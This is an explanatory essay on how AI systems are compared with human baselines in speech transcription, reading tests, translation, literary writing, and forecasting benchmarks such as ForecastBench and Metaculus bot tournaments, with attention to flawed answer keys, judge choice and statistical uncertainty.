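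The reference transcripts were written by other people, who also made mistakes. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that conversational speech has no objective ground truth apart from human transcription. With read speech, evaluators can at least check the original text.

Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, hired a linguist to correct the Switchboard reference transcripts. Most of the corrections restored contractions, because a script had changed every "I'm" to "I am", and likewise for other contractions, whatever the speaker had said. With the new references and some changes to the scoring rules, the error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell from 4.3% to 2.3%, which means that nearly half of its recorded errors had come from the references and the scoring.

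Faria and colleagues also bought transcripts from commercial services:

| Transcriber | Price per minute | Word error rate | Share of transcribed words that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human service | $2.75 | 4.3% | 97.5% |
| Second human service | $1.25 | 4.8% | 97.3% |
| Third human service | $2.00 | 11.7% | 97.2% |
| "First draft" human service | $0.79 | 13.0% | 97.3% |
| Best commercial software | $0.03 | 4.5% | 96.4% |
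| IBM's research system | – | 2.3% | 98.1% |

A human baseline taken from a professional transcript could therefore have a word error rate from 4.3% to 13%, depending on the service. The two services with high error rates mostly left words out, and the words they wrote down were about as accurate as the other services'. Many clients may prefer a transcript that leaves out each "uh" and repeated word, but the word error rate counts every omission as a mistake.

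IBM's system beat every human service here, but it had the advantage of running on recordings already divided into utterances. The references may have slightly favoured the people, because the linguist could consult the four human transcripts but none of the machine ones.

Humans and machines can also make different kinds of mistakes at the same error rate. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, reexamined Microsoft's transcripts and found that people were more likely to miss words, while the system was more likely to transcribe them incorrectly. In CallHome, the human transcribers missed over 13% of conversational words such as "uh-huh" and "um". Those omissions matter little to someone who needs the gist of a call, but a wrong name or number could matter a lot.

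### Where speech recognition stands now

On clear speech, good transcription software now beats ordinary listeners. In *Too Good to Be True*, de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026) asked 20 people to transcribe short recordings, which they could pause and replay. The listeners scored 95.1% on clean speech and 85.6% on noisy speech, while OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo scored 98.1% and 94.1%. The listeners weren't professional transcribers, but the 8.5-point gap on noisy speech is large.

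Careful transcribers can still do better than software on some material. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) reports a software error rate of 5.14%, measured against human transcripts, while two people who transcribed the same clips differed by 2.57%. The paper calls this gap modest, but it probably understates the software's disadvantage, because both figures include human errors. If each person gets about 1.3% of words wrong, and rarely the same ones, two people will differ on about 2.6%. The software's 5.14% would then include about 1.3 points of human error and 3.8 points of its own, roughly three times a person's error rate.

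The choice of human listeners matters most when strangers can't understand the speech. *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026) describes a system built for one Czech speaker with severely impaired speech. Eight people who didn't know the speaker had an average character error rate of 1.18, or more errors than there were characters to transcribe. An empty transcript would have scored 1.0. The best human listener, an assistant used to hearing the speaker without visual cues, scored 0.42, significantly better than the system. Unlike the strangers, the assistant also knew what the speaker was likely to say.

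Speech systems also perform poorly when voices overlap. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested voice assistants on scenes with several speakers. When the facts an assistant needed came up only in background talk, the best system handled 19.8% of the English scenes correctly. The task is harder than transcription because the assistant must also work out what to do with what it hears.

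### Reading tests

The best-known parity claims in reading concerned SuperGLUE, the set of ten language tasks described earlier, and SQuAD, a test in which the reader answers questions by marking a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. By 2023, the best systems had passed the human scores on six of the SuperGLUE tasks and on both versions of SQuAD.

Only one SuperGLUE task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, used an averaged human score. Individuals scored between 79% and 82% on it, and their average of 80% was higher than the best system's 77.7%. A majority vote would probably have widened the gap. On most other tasks, the human score came from a vote among five crowdworkers who had passed a screening round. For six tasks, only workers who did at least as well as the median worker in training could take part, so the crowd was a somewhat selected group.

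People and systems also answered different numbers of questions. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues found that systems took each full test, while human scores often came from a small sample, in some tasks only 100 questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the human sample was about 3% of the test. The human score was 89.0%, and the best of the top five systems scored 92.4%. With 100 questions, the margin of error on a score near 90% is about six points, so the 3.4-point gap can't show which was better.

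SQuAD's first version scored one worker's answer against those of other workers. For a question about when a ship sank, one worker might mark "1912" while the others mark "in April 1912". All of them understood the passage, but exact matching would count the first worker's answer as wrong. A system can learn from thousands of training examples how long the workers' answers usually are, and so lose fewer points to such mismatches.

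For the second version, SQuAD2.0, the researchers chose the human answer by majority vote. The best system outscored people by 8.3 points on the first version and 4.1 on the second. The vote may explain some of that difference, but SQuAD2.0 also added questions with no answer, so the two leads aren't directly comparable.

Tedeschi and colleagues conclude that these human baselines are unreliable and that the comparisons were unfair to people. That undermines claims of superhuman reading, but it doesn't show that the systems were worse than people. On MultiRC, which asks about passages of several sentences, four native speakers answered the whole test and voted, and the best system still scored 7.8 points higher. Tedeschi and colleagues suspect that the speakers' pay, which is unknown, explains part of their error rate.

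Neither test is of much use for evaluating current AI. The systems that beat the human scores in 2023 were trained specifically for these tasks, and the general-purpose ChatGPT of the time scored lower than people. General-purpose models have since improved so much that developers now use far harder tests.

### When people write the answer key

When human labels are the answer key, a system loses points wherever it is right and the labels are wrong. Suppose several people label each item, the majority label becomes the key, and the key is right 90% of the time. A perfect system would score 90%, while a system that matched the key, errors included, would score 100%. The majority vote scores 100% by definition, so no system can beat it. The same problem arises in medicine, where expert agreement often serves as the key.

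Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, propose a way to show, without knowing the true answers, that a system is more accurate than the average labeller. They calculate the highest accuracy the labellers could plausibly have and the lowest the system could plausibly have, and conclude that the system is better if its lowest is above their highest.

The labellers' maximum comes from how often they agree. Two people who are both right must agree, so they agree at least as often as they are both right. If each is right with probability *p*, and being right is no less likely for one when the other is right, then both are right at least *p*² of the time. This gives

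*p*² ≤ rate of agreement, so *p* ≤ √(rate of agreement)

Two people who agree on 81% of items can't average more than 90% accuracy. For a larger group, Xu and colleagues use the average agreement over all pairs.

The system's minimum is its score against the majority label, provided that on items where the majority is wrong, the system is more likely to give the right label than any particular wrong one. It then gains no more points by sharing the majority's mistakes than it loses by being right when the majority is wrong.

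Xu and colleagues applied the method to three sets of labels. Two come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, in which people judge how positive a sentence is. The third records whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Task | Most the average labeller could score | Best system's score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, two classes | 93.9% | 97.1% |
| Sentiment, five classes | 66.0% | 59.1% |
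| Inference, three classes | 87.9% | 91.9% |

By this method, the best systems beat the average labeller on two of the tasks. After accounting for sample size, Xu and colleagues were 99.99% confident of the inference result but only 62% confident of the two-class sentiment result. The five-class result doesn't show that people were better, because the system's true accuracy could be higher than its minimum.

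Those confidence figures depend on a demanding assumption about the majority's mistakes. With two classes, the system must be right more than half the time on the items that most labellers got wrong. Sarcastic reviews might mislead both the labellers and the system, particularly if the system learned from labels by similar people. A system that had learned all the labellers' mistakes would match the answer key perfectly, and the method would wrongly certify it as superhuman.

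Xu and colleagues checked their assumptions on two tasks with known answers, in which ten crowdworkers picked the most common colour or shape in images, and the assumptions held. But the systems in that check had trained on computer-generated images, so they couldn't have learned human labelling errors. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of true answers wherever possible, which would help to detect when a system has learned such errors.

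The method also compares the system only with the average labeller, so a system could pass and still be less accurate than the best labeller or the majority vote.

### Changing the judges of translation

A text can have many good translations, so evaluators usually ask people to judge translations instead of scoring them against an answer key. The choice of judges therefore matters as much as the choice of translators.

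Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowdworkers had scored how well translations of news articles conveyed the meaning of the Chinese, judging one sentence at a time. The system's scores weren't significantly different from those of the professional translations, which is how the team defined parity.

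In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators choose between the same system's output and a human translation, sometimes for single sentences and sometimes for whole documents.

| What the professionals judged | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
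| Meaning, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

Professional judges who compared single sentences for meaning still had no significant preference for the human translations, so replacing the crowdworkers wasn't enough to overturn Microsoft's result. Showing judges whole documents moved the human translations from nine points behind to 15 ahead. Only a reader of the whole article will notice, for example, that a system has translated a company's name differently in each paragraph.

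On fluency, the professionals preferred the human translations by 19 points when they saw single sentences and by 28 when they saw them in context. The 19-point lead might come from the change of judges or the change of question, because Microsoft's crowdworkers had scored only meaning.

*Attaining the Unattainable?* (Toral, Castilho and colleagues, 2018) found that about half of the "Chinese" test sentences had been translated from English for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler, so it is easier to translate back. On sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine translations. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between the two than non-experts did.

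*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) made the comparison on a larger scale, using the leading systems from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. Crowdworkers had ranked some of the systems about level with human translators. Professional translators, who saw whole documents and marked each error with its type and severity, clearly preferred the human translations. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowdworkers did. The professionals also used a more detailed scoring method, so their expertise doesn't explain all of the difference.

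WMT has since changed its methods, and its 2025 evaluation used professional annotators, documents of several paragraphs and deliberately difficult texts. Many of the competing systems were general-purpose language models. A claim of parity under these conditions would mean much more than the 2018 claim did.

### Experts and lay readers of literary writing

The scoring method can matter as much as the judges' expertise. *How Good Are LLMs for Literary Translation, Really?* (Zhang, Zhao and Eger, 2025) compared published translations of literature with those of language models. Professional translators who gave each translation an overall score preferred the human version about 94% of the time. The figure was about 42% for students who marked individual errors and about 82% for students who picked the best and worst translations. Counting errors can miss that a translation is dull when it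 has no identifiable errors.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared short passages by writers with graduate training and by AI models, both imitating the styles of 50 award-winning authors. The 159 expert and lay readers judged the passages without knowing which were which. When the models worked from instructions and examples, the experts strongly preferred the human writing for both style and quality, while lay readers gave mixed verdicts. A developer who had asked only lay readers might have reported near parity.

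The researchers then fine-tuned ChatGPT on each author's complete works, and the experts preferred the AI's passages on both counts.

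## ForecastBench: language models against the median superforecaster

ForecastBench is an ongoing test of how well AI systems predict future events. The Forecasting Research Institute launched it in 2024. Its questions cover only events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training. The main human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who took part once, in July 2024. Since then, the best AI systems have gone from clearly behind the superforecasters' median forecast to roughly level with it.

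### The questions and the people

The benchmark releases a new question set every two weeks, currently with 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions. Market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where a crowd has already put a probability on the event. One example is whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. Software generates the dataset questions by filling in templates with regularly updated data, such as share prices, temperatures and counts of riots. Forecasters answer each dataset question for up to eight dates, from a week to ten years ahead.

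The human survey used 200 questions from the July 2024 round. *ForecastBench* describes two groups:

| | General public | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 39 |
| Questions assigned to each person | 20 | 20 |
| Time allowed | one hour | nine days |
| Pay for the main survey | $10 | $1,000 plus bonuses |
| Average forecasts per question | 49 | 8 |

About halfway through the nine days, the superforecasters moved to a group stage where they could see each other's forecasts and reasons, discuss the questions and change their answers. They could also answer extra questions. Eight forecasts per question works out to about 40 questions per person, twice the number assigned.

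For each question, the baseline is the median of the group's forecasts. If five people say 10%, 15%, 20%, 30% and 90%, the median is 20%, and it would still be 20% if the last person had said 35%. Using the median instead of the mean made much more difference for the public than for the superforecasters. *AIA Forecaster* calculates that on the 2024 questions the public's median scored 0.145 and its mean 0.159, while the superforecasters' median scored 0.111 and their mean 0.112.

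In the first results, the best AI model was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are Brier scores, so lower is better:

| | Dataset questions | Market questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 0.118 | 0.074 | 0.096 |
| Public median | 0.153 | 0.089 | 0.121 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.138 | 0.107 | 0.122 |

The superforecasters come first however the two kinds of question are combined, but Claude's rough tie with the public depends on the method. The benchmark's overall score is the average of the dataset and market scores, although there were 422 dataset forecasts and only 76 market forecasts. If every forecast counted equally, Claude would have beaten the public, with a lower score of about 0.133 against about 0.143.

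### Comparing people from 2024 with later models

Newer models answer newer questions, which may be easier or harder than the ones the superforecasters faced. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute therefore began to adjust scores for difficulty. It subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's squared error:

adjusted score = (*p* − *o*)² − difficulty

For a market question, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts were due. If the price was 80% and the event happened, the difficulty is 0.04. A forecaster who said 90% has a squared error of 0.01 and an adjusted score of 0.01 − 0.04 = −0.03, which is better than the zero they would have got by submitting the market price.

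Dataset questions have no market price, so the Institute uses a statistical model that treats each squared error as the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect. This lets it compare forecasters who never answered the same questions. For example, if the superforecasters beat model A by 0.02 on the 2024 questions, and model B later beats model A by 0.03 on new ones, the Institute would estimate that B is 0.01 better than the superforecasters.

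The comparison is accurate only if model A, which links model B to the superforecasters, stays equally good at forecasting. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so A may have been a worse forecaster by the time it was compared with B, in which case the estimate of B's lead over the superforecasters is too large. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a reanalysis of the benchmark's data and code, the Institute limits this problem by leaving models out of the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past the end of their training data.

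The leaderboard has also changed its scoring scale. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (2026) introduced the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100 and someone who always says 50% gets 50. Higher scores are now better, but the change doesn't affect the rankings.

### From a tie with the public to parity with superforecasters

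The overall scores in the table are Brier scores. The April 2026 figures correspond to index scores of 70.9 and 67.9, which *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reproduces from the leaderboard.

| | Superforecaster median | Leading AI system |
|---|---|---|
| First results | 0.096 | 0.122 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| October 2025 | 0.081 | 0.101 (GPT-4.5) |
| April 2026 | 0.085 | 0.103 (Cassi) |

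Scores are comparable only within a row. The superforecasters made no new forecasts after 2024, and their score changed because the scoring method and the set of resolved questions did.

*How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes GPT-4.5's gap of 0.02 behind the superforecasters in October 2025 as "modest". The superforecasters' score was 68% of the way from the score for always answering 50% to a perfect score, and GPT-4.5's was 60% of the way. The public median had fallen from second on the leaderboard a year earlier to 22nd. A linear extrapolation of the models' improvement put parity with superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

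Forecasters expected a longer wait. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark's superforecasters by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2033.

Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from Cassi AI, which builds forecasting systems, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, as were entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters. Another 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions and is less stable. Four Google DeepMind models had been ahead on that leaderboard in March, but three had dropped back by mid-April.

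The evidence for overall parity is a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system. If the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The gap is therefore no reason to think that they differ, but it doesn't prove that they are equal, because a test with too little data can miss a real difference.

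The April figures give a rough idea of how large a difference the test could have missed. The 95% intervals were 69.2 to 72.7 for the superforecasters and 66.9 to 69.0 for Cassi. If the uncertainty was similar in July, a p-value of 0.41 is compatible with anything from a two-point lead for the superforecasters to a two-point lead for the system. To show equality, the Institute would have to choose a margin in advance, such as one point, and find that the whole interval for the difference fell within it.

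The true uncertainty is probably larger still. The superforecasters' score is based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 dataset forecasts, but those forecasts cover only about 110 questions, each with several dates. A share price that is above some level in 30 days is likely to be above it in 90 days too. *ForecastBench* acknowledges that its tests treat questions as independent and so may overstate confidence.

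A high p-value can be weak evidence that two groups forecast equally well. An older study, *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), compared the median of a group of language models with the median of a human crowd and found Brier scores of 0.20 and 0.19 respectively, with a p-value of 0.85. The test had only 31 questions, and its standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 0.08 on the difference, which is three times the gap between the superforecasters and the public in ForecastBench's first results.

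ForecastBench also tests many AI systems against one human score. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that with enough evaluations, one system will eventually pass by chance. This is the best-of-*k* problem, with hundreds of entries in place of repeated attempts. It is a good reason to doubt any claim based on the top entry's exact rank, but it is less of a problem for the parity claim, because systems from three separate developers scored close to the superforecasters.

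The Institute cautiously described the results as more consistent with parity than with outperformance. De Neufville (2026) repeats that description in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, and he now works with a company that builds AI forecasters. By November, Alexander (2026) had made a stronger claim in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writing that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions and citing the July announcement among other evidence.

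### One model against a group's median

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* commented that the comparison was unfair to AI because GPT-4.5 was a single model, while the superforecasters' score came from the median of a crowd. The reader suggested comparing one model with one forecaster, or a crowd of models with a crowd of forecasters, and asked how the best model compared with the best individual.

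*ForecastBench* gives scores only for the two medians and describes the individual forecasts as forthcoming. But the averaging formula from earlier gives a rough estimate of the average superforecaster's score, which is the score of their mean forecast (0.112) plus the variance of the individual forecasts. If individual forecasts were typically 10 percentage points from the group's mean, the variance would be 0.01 and the average superforecaster would score about 0.122. If they were typically 15 points away, the average score would be about 0.135.

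On those assumptions, a typical superforecaster was between 0.01 and 0.025 worse than the group's median. GPT-4.5 trailed the median by 0.02 in October 2025, so it may already have been about as accurate as a typical superforecaster when the headline result was still that superforecasters beat every model. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.122 on the 2024 questions in *AIA Forecaster*'s tests, which supports the same conclusion. But the real spread could be smaller than 10 points, because the superforecasters saw each other's forecasts before the end.

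By July 2026 the objection was much weaker, because the leading AI systems also pooled forecasts. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyse their reasoning to produce the final number. *AIA Forecaster* describes a similar design from the investment firm Bridgewater, in which several AI agents research a question separately and a supervisor agent investigates their disagreements. The last step moves the forecast closer to 0% or 100%, to correct for language models' tendency to hedge.

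The superforecasters' forecasts, about eight of them, were combined by a plain median, with no supervisor and no extremizing. Those two steps can change the ranking. With both steps, Bridgewater's system scored 0.108 on the 2024 questions, slightly better than the superforecasters' 0.111. Without them it scored about 0.114, slightly worse, although neither gap is large enough to show a real difference.

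Bridgewater's test was also retrospective. Its agents searched the web for news from before each event, and *AIA Forecaster* estimates that 1.65% of the search results revealed later information. In its review *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), Metaculus is sceptical of parity claims based on such backtests but rates Bridgewater's the most careful. The ForecastBench leaderboard avoids such leaks because its entrants forecast before the outcome exists.

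### People working alone, in 2024

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, thinks the baseline is too low. *Not So Fast*, its reply to the July announcement, describes the baseline as a snapshot of individuals "working largely alone, with minimal updating". Good Judgment usually has its forecasters discuss a question and revise their forecasts as news arrives, and in the Good Judgment Project's randomized experiments, teams did better than individuals.

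The superforecasters could discuss the questions during about half of the nine days, so "largely alone" is an overstatement. But this was still far from Good Judgment's normal practice. According to the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, a basic project has at least 16 superforecasters per question, along with structured aggregation, "red teams" that look for flaws in the group's reasoning, and later updates.

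Doubling the number of forecasters might add little to the human score. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, eight forecasters are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones, and 16 are equivalent to 2.9. Updating would improve the human score, but the AI systems also submit each round's forecasts only once, so letting only the humans update would create a new mismatch. Longer discussion and better aggregation are the more serious omissions, because a client could buy both from human forecasters and the AI side already has its own versions of them.

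Good Judgment also complains that the human baseline stays fixed while the AI systems keep improving. Part of the complaint is statistical, since each year lengthens the chain of comparisons between the 2024 questions and the current ones, and the Institute agrees that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. The systems' developers have also had two years to study the dataset templates, which were new to the superforecasters when they made their forecasts.

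Human forecasters may also have improved since 2024 by using AI. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a study of 991 people in which access to an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, improved forecasting accuracy by 24% to 28%. A superforecaster using a 2026 model might be much more accurate than the 2024 baseline. Comparing AI with AI-assisted superforecasters would help determine whether human forecasters still add anything, but not whether AI can match people who work without it.

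A frozen baseline doesn't even keep a fixed score, as the leaderboard's results for market questions show:

| Brier Index, market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecaster median | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Cassi's best system | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Market price on the day forecasts were due | 76.3 | 72.3 |

The superforecasters' index score fell by almost five points in four months, although they made no new forecasts and their adjusted score stayed at −0.0173. The benchmark converts adjusted scores into index scores by adding back the market's average squared error over all its questions. Dominus found that this average rose by 37% between the two dates because the newer questions were harder for the markets, and that the rise lowered everyone's index score.

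The drift that lowered the human forecasters' score also lowered the AI systems' scores, so it alone doesn't explain why the AI system overtook them. Cassi's system did improve. In April it was slightly less accurate than the market price, and by August a newer version was much more accurate than the market price. However, the human score is still based on 57 questions.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. It says AI systems have an obvious advantage on dataset questions, which can be answered well by looking up many time series and calculating how often something has happened before. The Institute agrees, and considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill in some ways. But Good Judgment says many market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, also resemble dataset questions. All the questions have yes-or-no answers, while most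 of the company's clients want a range of possibilities.

Alexander, who spoke to people at the Institute, reports that experts still think AI is worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Copying the market price

Each market question comes with the market's price from ten days before forecasts are due, so a system can do fairly well by copying other people's forecast. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that it submitted the price unchanged on 26 of 122 questions. They concluded that its score on the market questions was little evidence of its underlying ability.

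Some models would have scored better by copying the market price. On the 2024 market questions, the price alone scored about 0.096, according to *AIA Forecaster*, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given the price and scored 0.107. The superforecasters scored 0.074.

In July 2026, Good Judgment complained that nobody had explored whether the newer systems were also just repackaging market prices. Dominus did so a few weeks later and calculated that a forecaster who always submitted the price shown would score 70.9 on the index. On the leaderboard, 204 of the 273 entries did no better. The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Even a system that copied the fresher price on the due date would have scored only 72.3, so copying can't explain Cassi's result.

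It is less certain whether anyone beats the market. Dominus tested 527 entries, and 442 of them were significantly worse than the market price on the due date. None was significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, Cassi's system and the superforecasters were both significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus argues that these two don't need the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. This argument holds for the superforecasters, whom the Institute chose in 2024. It is weaker for Cassi's system, because the Institute drew attention to it after seeing it do well on many of the same questions.

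The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some relied on them. One wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". The comparison is therefore fair, but it measures how much each side can improve on a crowd's forecast it has already seen. Their ability to forecast without one could be very different. The Institute's own basic models, which have no access to news, score 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. The lower score is barely better than the score for always saying 50%.

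Systems that can search for news depend much less on the market price. Bridgewater's system scored 0.075 on the 2024 market questions with the price and 0.085 without it, still better than the market's 0.096. These scores come from the retrospective test, so leaked information may have helped a little.

Good Judgment's counterexample is a *Financial Times* experiment on US interest-rate decisions. The superforecasters beat the market, while the AI system did about as well as the market and, according to its written reasoning, relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, the superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%. The market-implied probability was in the low 90s, and the AI system's forecast dipped below 90%. But the central bank normally makes only eight such decisions a year, and when an event happens, a forecast of 100% scores only slightly better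 than one of 92%. The experiment shows that an AI system can rely on market prices where a good market exists, but it is weak evidence about which forecaster is better.

### The next superforecaster round

The Institute planned to survey superforecasters again in fall 2026. Alexander's article of 19 November still uses the July comparison and cites no newer human results, so the parity claim is still based on forecasts from 2024.

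In a new survey, people and current AI systems could answer the same questions, so they could be compared directly instead of through older models. Good Judgment expects that a survey with the old design would only "reset the clock" on the problem. It would prefer an open competition in which people and AI systems update their forecasts over time, on questions that decision-makers have chosen. Publishing each superforecaster's score next to the median would also address the opposite complaint, that AI is held to a standard no individual has had to meet.

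Until then, the best check on the July claim comes from Metaculus, where people and bots do answer the same live questions. Wilson reports that a team of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots in summer 2026, but by a margin far too small to be significant.

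## Metaculus: bots and professional forecasters, singly and in teams

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems (bots) and a panel of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. It scores the bots and the professionals both individually and as teams, and the two methods can give very different impressions. In spring 2026, the team scores were too close to tell which team was better, but nine of the ten professionals individually ranked above every bot.

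### The two teams

A bot here is a program built around one or more language models. It typically searches for news, asks the models for several forecasts and combines them, so even a single bot's forecast is often a pooled one. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 tournament, in which 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public before 15 March.

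Metaculus randomly picked about a third of the questions for the professionals to answer. It chooses these forecasters for their records on the site and for explaining their reasoning clearly. They had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, so they were a deliberating panel. The bots forecast during the last 90 minutes of the three days, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

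Metaculus chooses the bot team by ranking the bots on the questions that the professionals don't answer and taking the top ten. Unlike IBM's choice of its best transcriber, this doesn't favour a lucky entrant, because a bot's luck on those questions doesn't carry over to the ones the professionals answer.

Metaculus then combines the members' forecasts into one team forecast per question. For yes-or-no questions, it takes the median of the members' probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, it takes the median for each option and rescales the results to add up to 100%. For numeric questions, it averages the members' probability distributions.

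### The head-to-head score

Metaculus compares the teams using the probability that each gave to what actually happened:

head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bot probability / professional probability)

One spring question was whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on 1 May 2026, and the answer was yes. If the bot team had forecast 60% and the professionals 75% (both invented numbers), the bots would have scored 100 × ln(0.60/0.75) = −22.3. If the answer had been no, the probabilities of the actual outcome would have been 40% and 25%, and the bots would have scored 100 × ln(0.40/0.25) = +47.0.

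Metaculus averages this score over all the questions, and zero means the teams did equally well. An average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, such as 57% instead of 70%.

This score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If the bots forecast 1%, the professionals forecast 5% and the event happens, the bots score −161. That one result would lower the average over 99 questions by 1.6 points, which is more than the gap between the teams in spring 2026.

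### Six seasons of results

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is an estimate from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for that season.

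The professionals won clearly in three of the first four seasons, and the bots seemed to be falling further behind. This may be partly because the 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, while Metaculus added numeric and multiple-choice questions in 2025 and notes that the professionals' lead tends to be larger on those. But even on the yes-or-no questions alone, the bots scored −14.8 in Q2 2025, which shows no obvious improvement.

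By spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed, and its interval is far from overlapping the one from Q2 2025. The spring interval is also less than half as wide as any earlier one, which suggests the two teams' forecasts had become much more alike.

Better models and better software around them were probably both causes. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which all use the same short prompt. The one running OpenAI's o3 came second out of 96 in Q2 2025, while the best of them in spring 2026 came 18th out of 173. Earlier results had hinted that a good design could make up for a weaker model. According to Wilson and Bash, a bot called ManticAI took third place in Q1 2025 using o3-mini, a weaker model than the o1 available at the time.

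The bots' small improvement from spring to summer 2026 has a p-value of 0.784, so it is no evidence that they got better. The summer interval is wide enough for either team to have been six points ahead. The professionals had the higher average in both seasons, and both reports have "Pros Beat Bots" in their headlines, but two equal teams could easily differ by the summer lead of 0.26 points by chance. It would also be too strong to say that the bots matched the professionals, and Wilson warns against reading the spring result as a tie.

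Spring looks like a comfortable win for the professionals if we count the questions each side won. They did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, and evenly matched teams would produce a split at least that uneven only about 1% of the time. The average scores were close because the bots won many of their questions by larger margins.

The average is still the better measure, because an overconfident team can win most questions and be less accurate overall. Suppose each event in a set has a 90% chance of happening, and one team forecasts 97% while the other correctly forecasts 90%. The first team wins nine questions out of ten by 7.5 points each and loses the tenth by 120, so its average score is 5.3 points lower. The 64% figure therefore can't show that the professionals were more accurate, though it doesn't show that they were overconfident either.

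### Level teams, unequal members

The team and individual results from 2026 look hard to reconcile:

| | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bot team against professional team | −1.25 | −0.26 |
| Professionals who outscored every bot | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Professionals among the ten best individuals | 9 | 6 |

The second row for spring suggests that AI was still behind nearly all of the best human forecasters, although the first row alone would suggest that it had roughly caught up with them.

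Both can be true because pooling helps most when the members of a team disagree. The professionals had seen each other's forecasts, so their individual scores already contained some of the benefit of pooling. The bots had worked separately, so the median had more to add. In this invented example, two events both happen:

| | First event | Second event | Average of 100 × ln(forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
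| Bot A | 90% | 50% | −39.9 |
| Bot B | 50% | 90% | −39.9 |
| Each of two professionals | 70% | 70% | −35.7 |
| Bot team | 70% | 70% | −35.7 |
| Professional team | 70% | 70% | −35.7 |

Each professional beats each bot by about four points per question, and the teams tie exactly.

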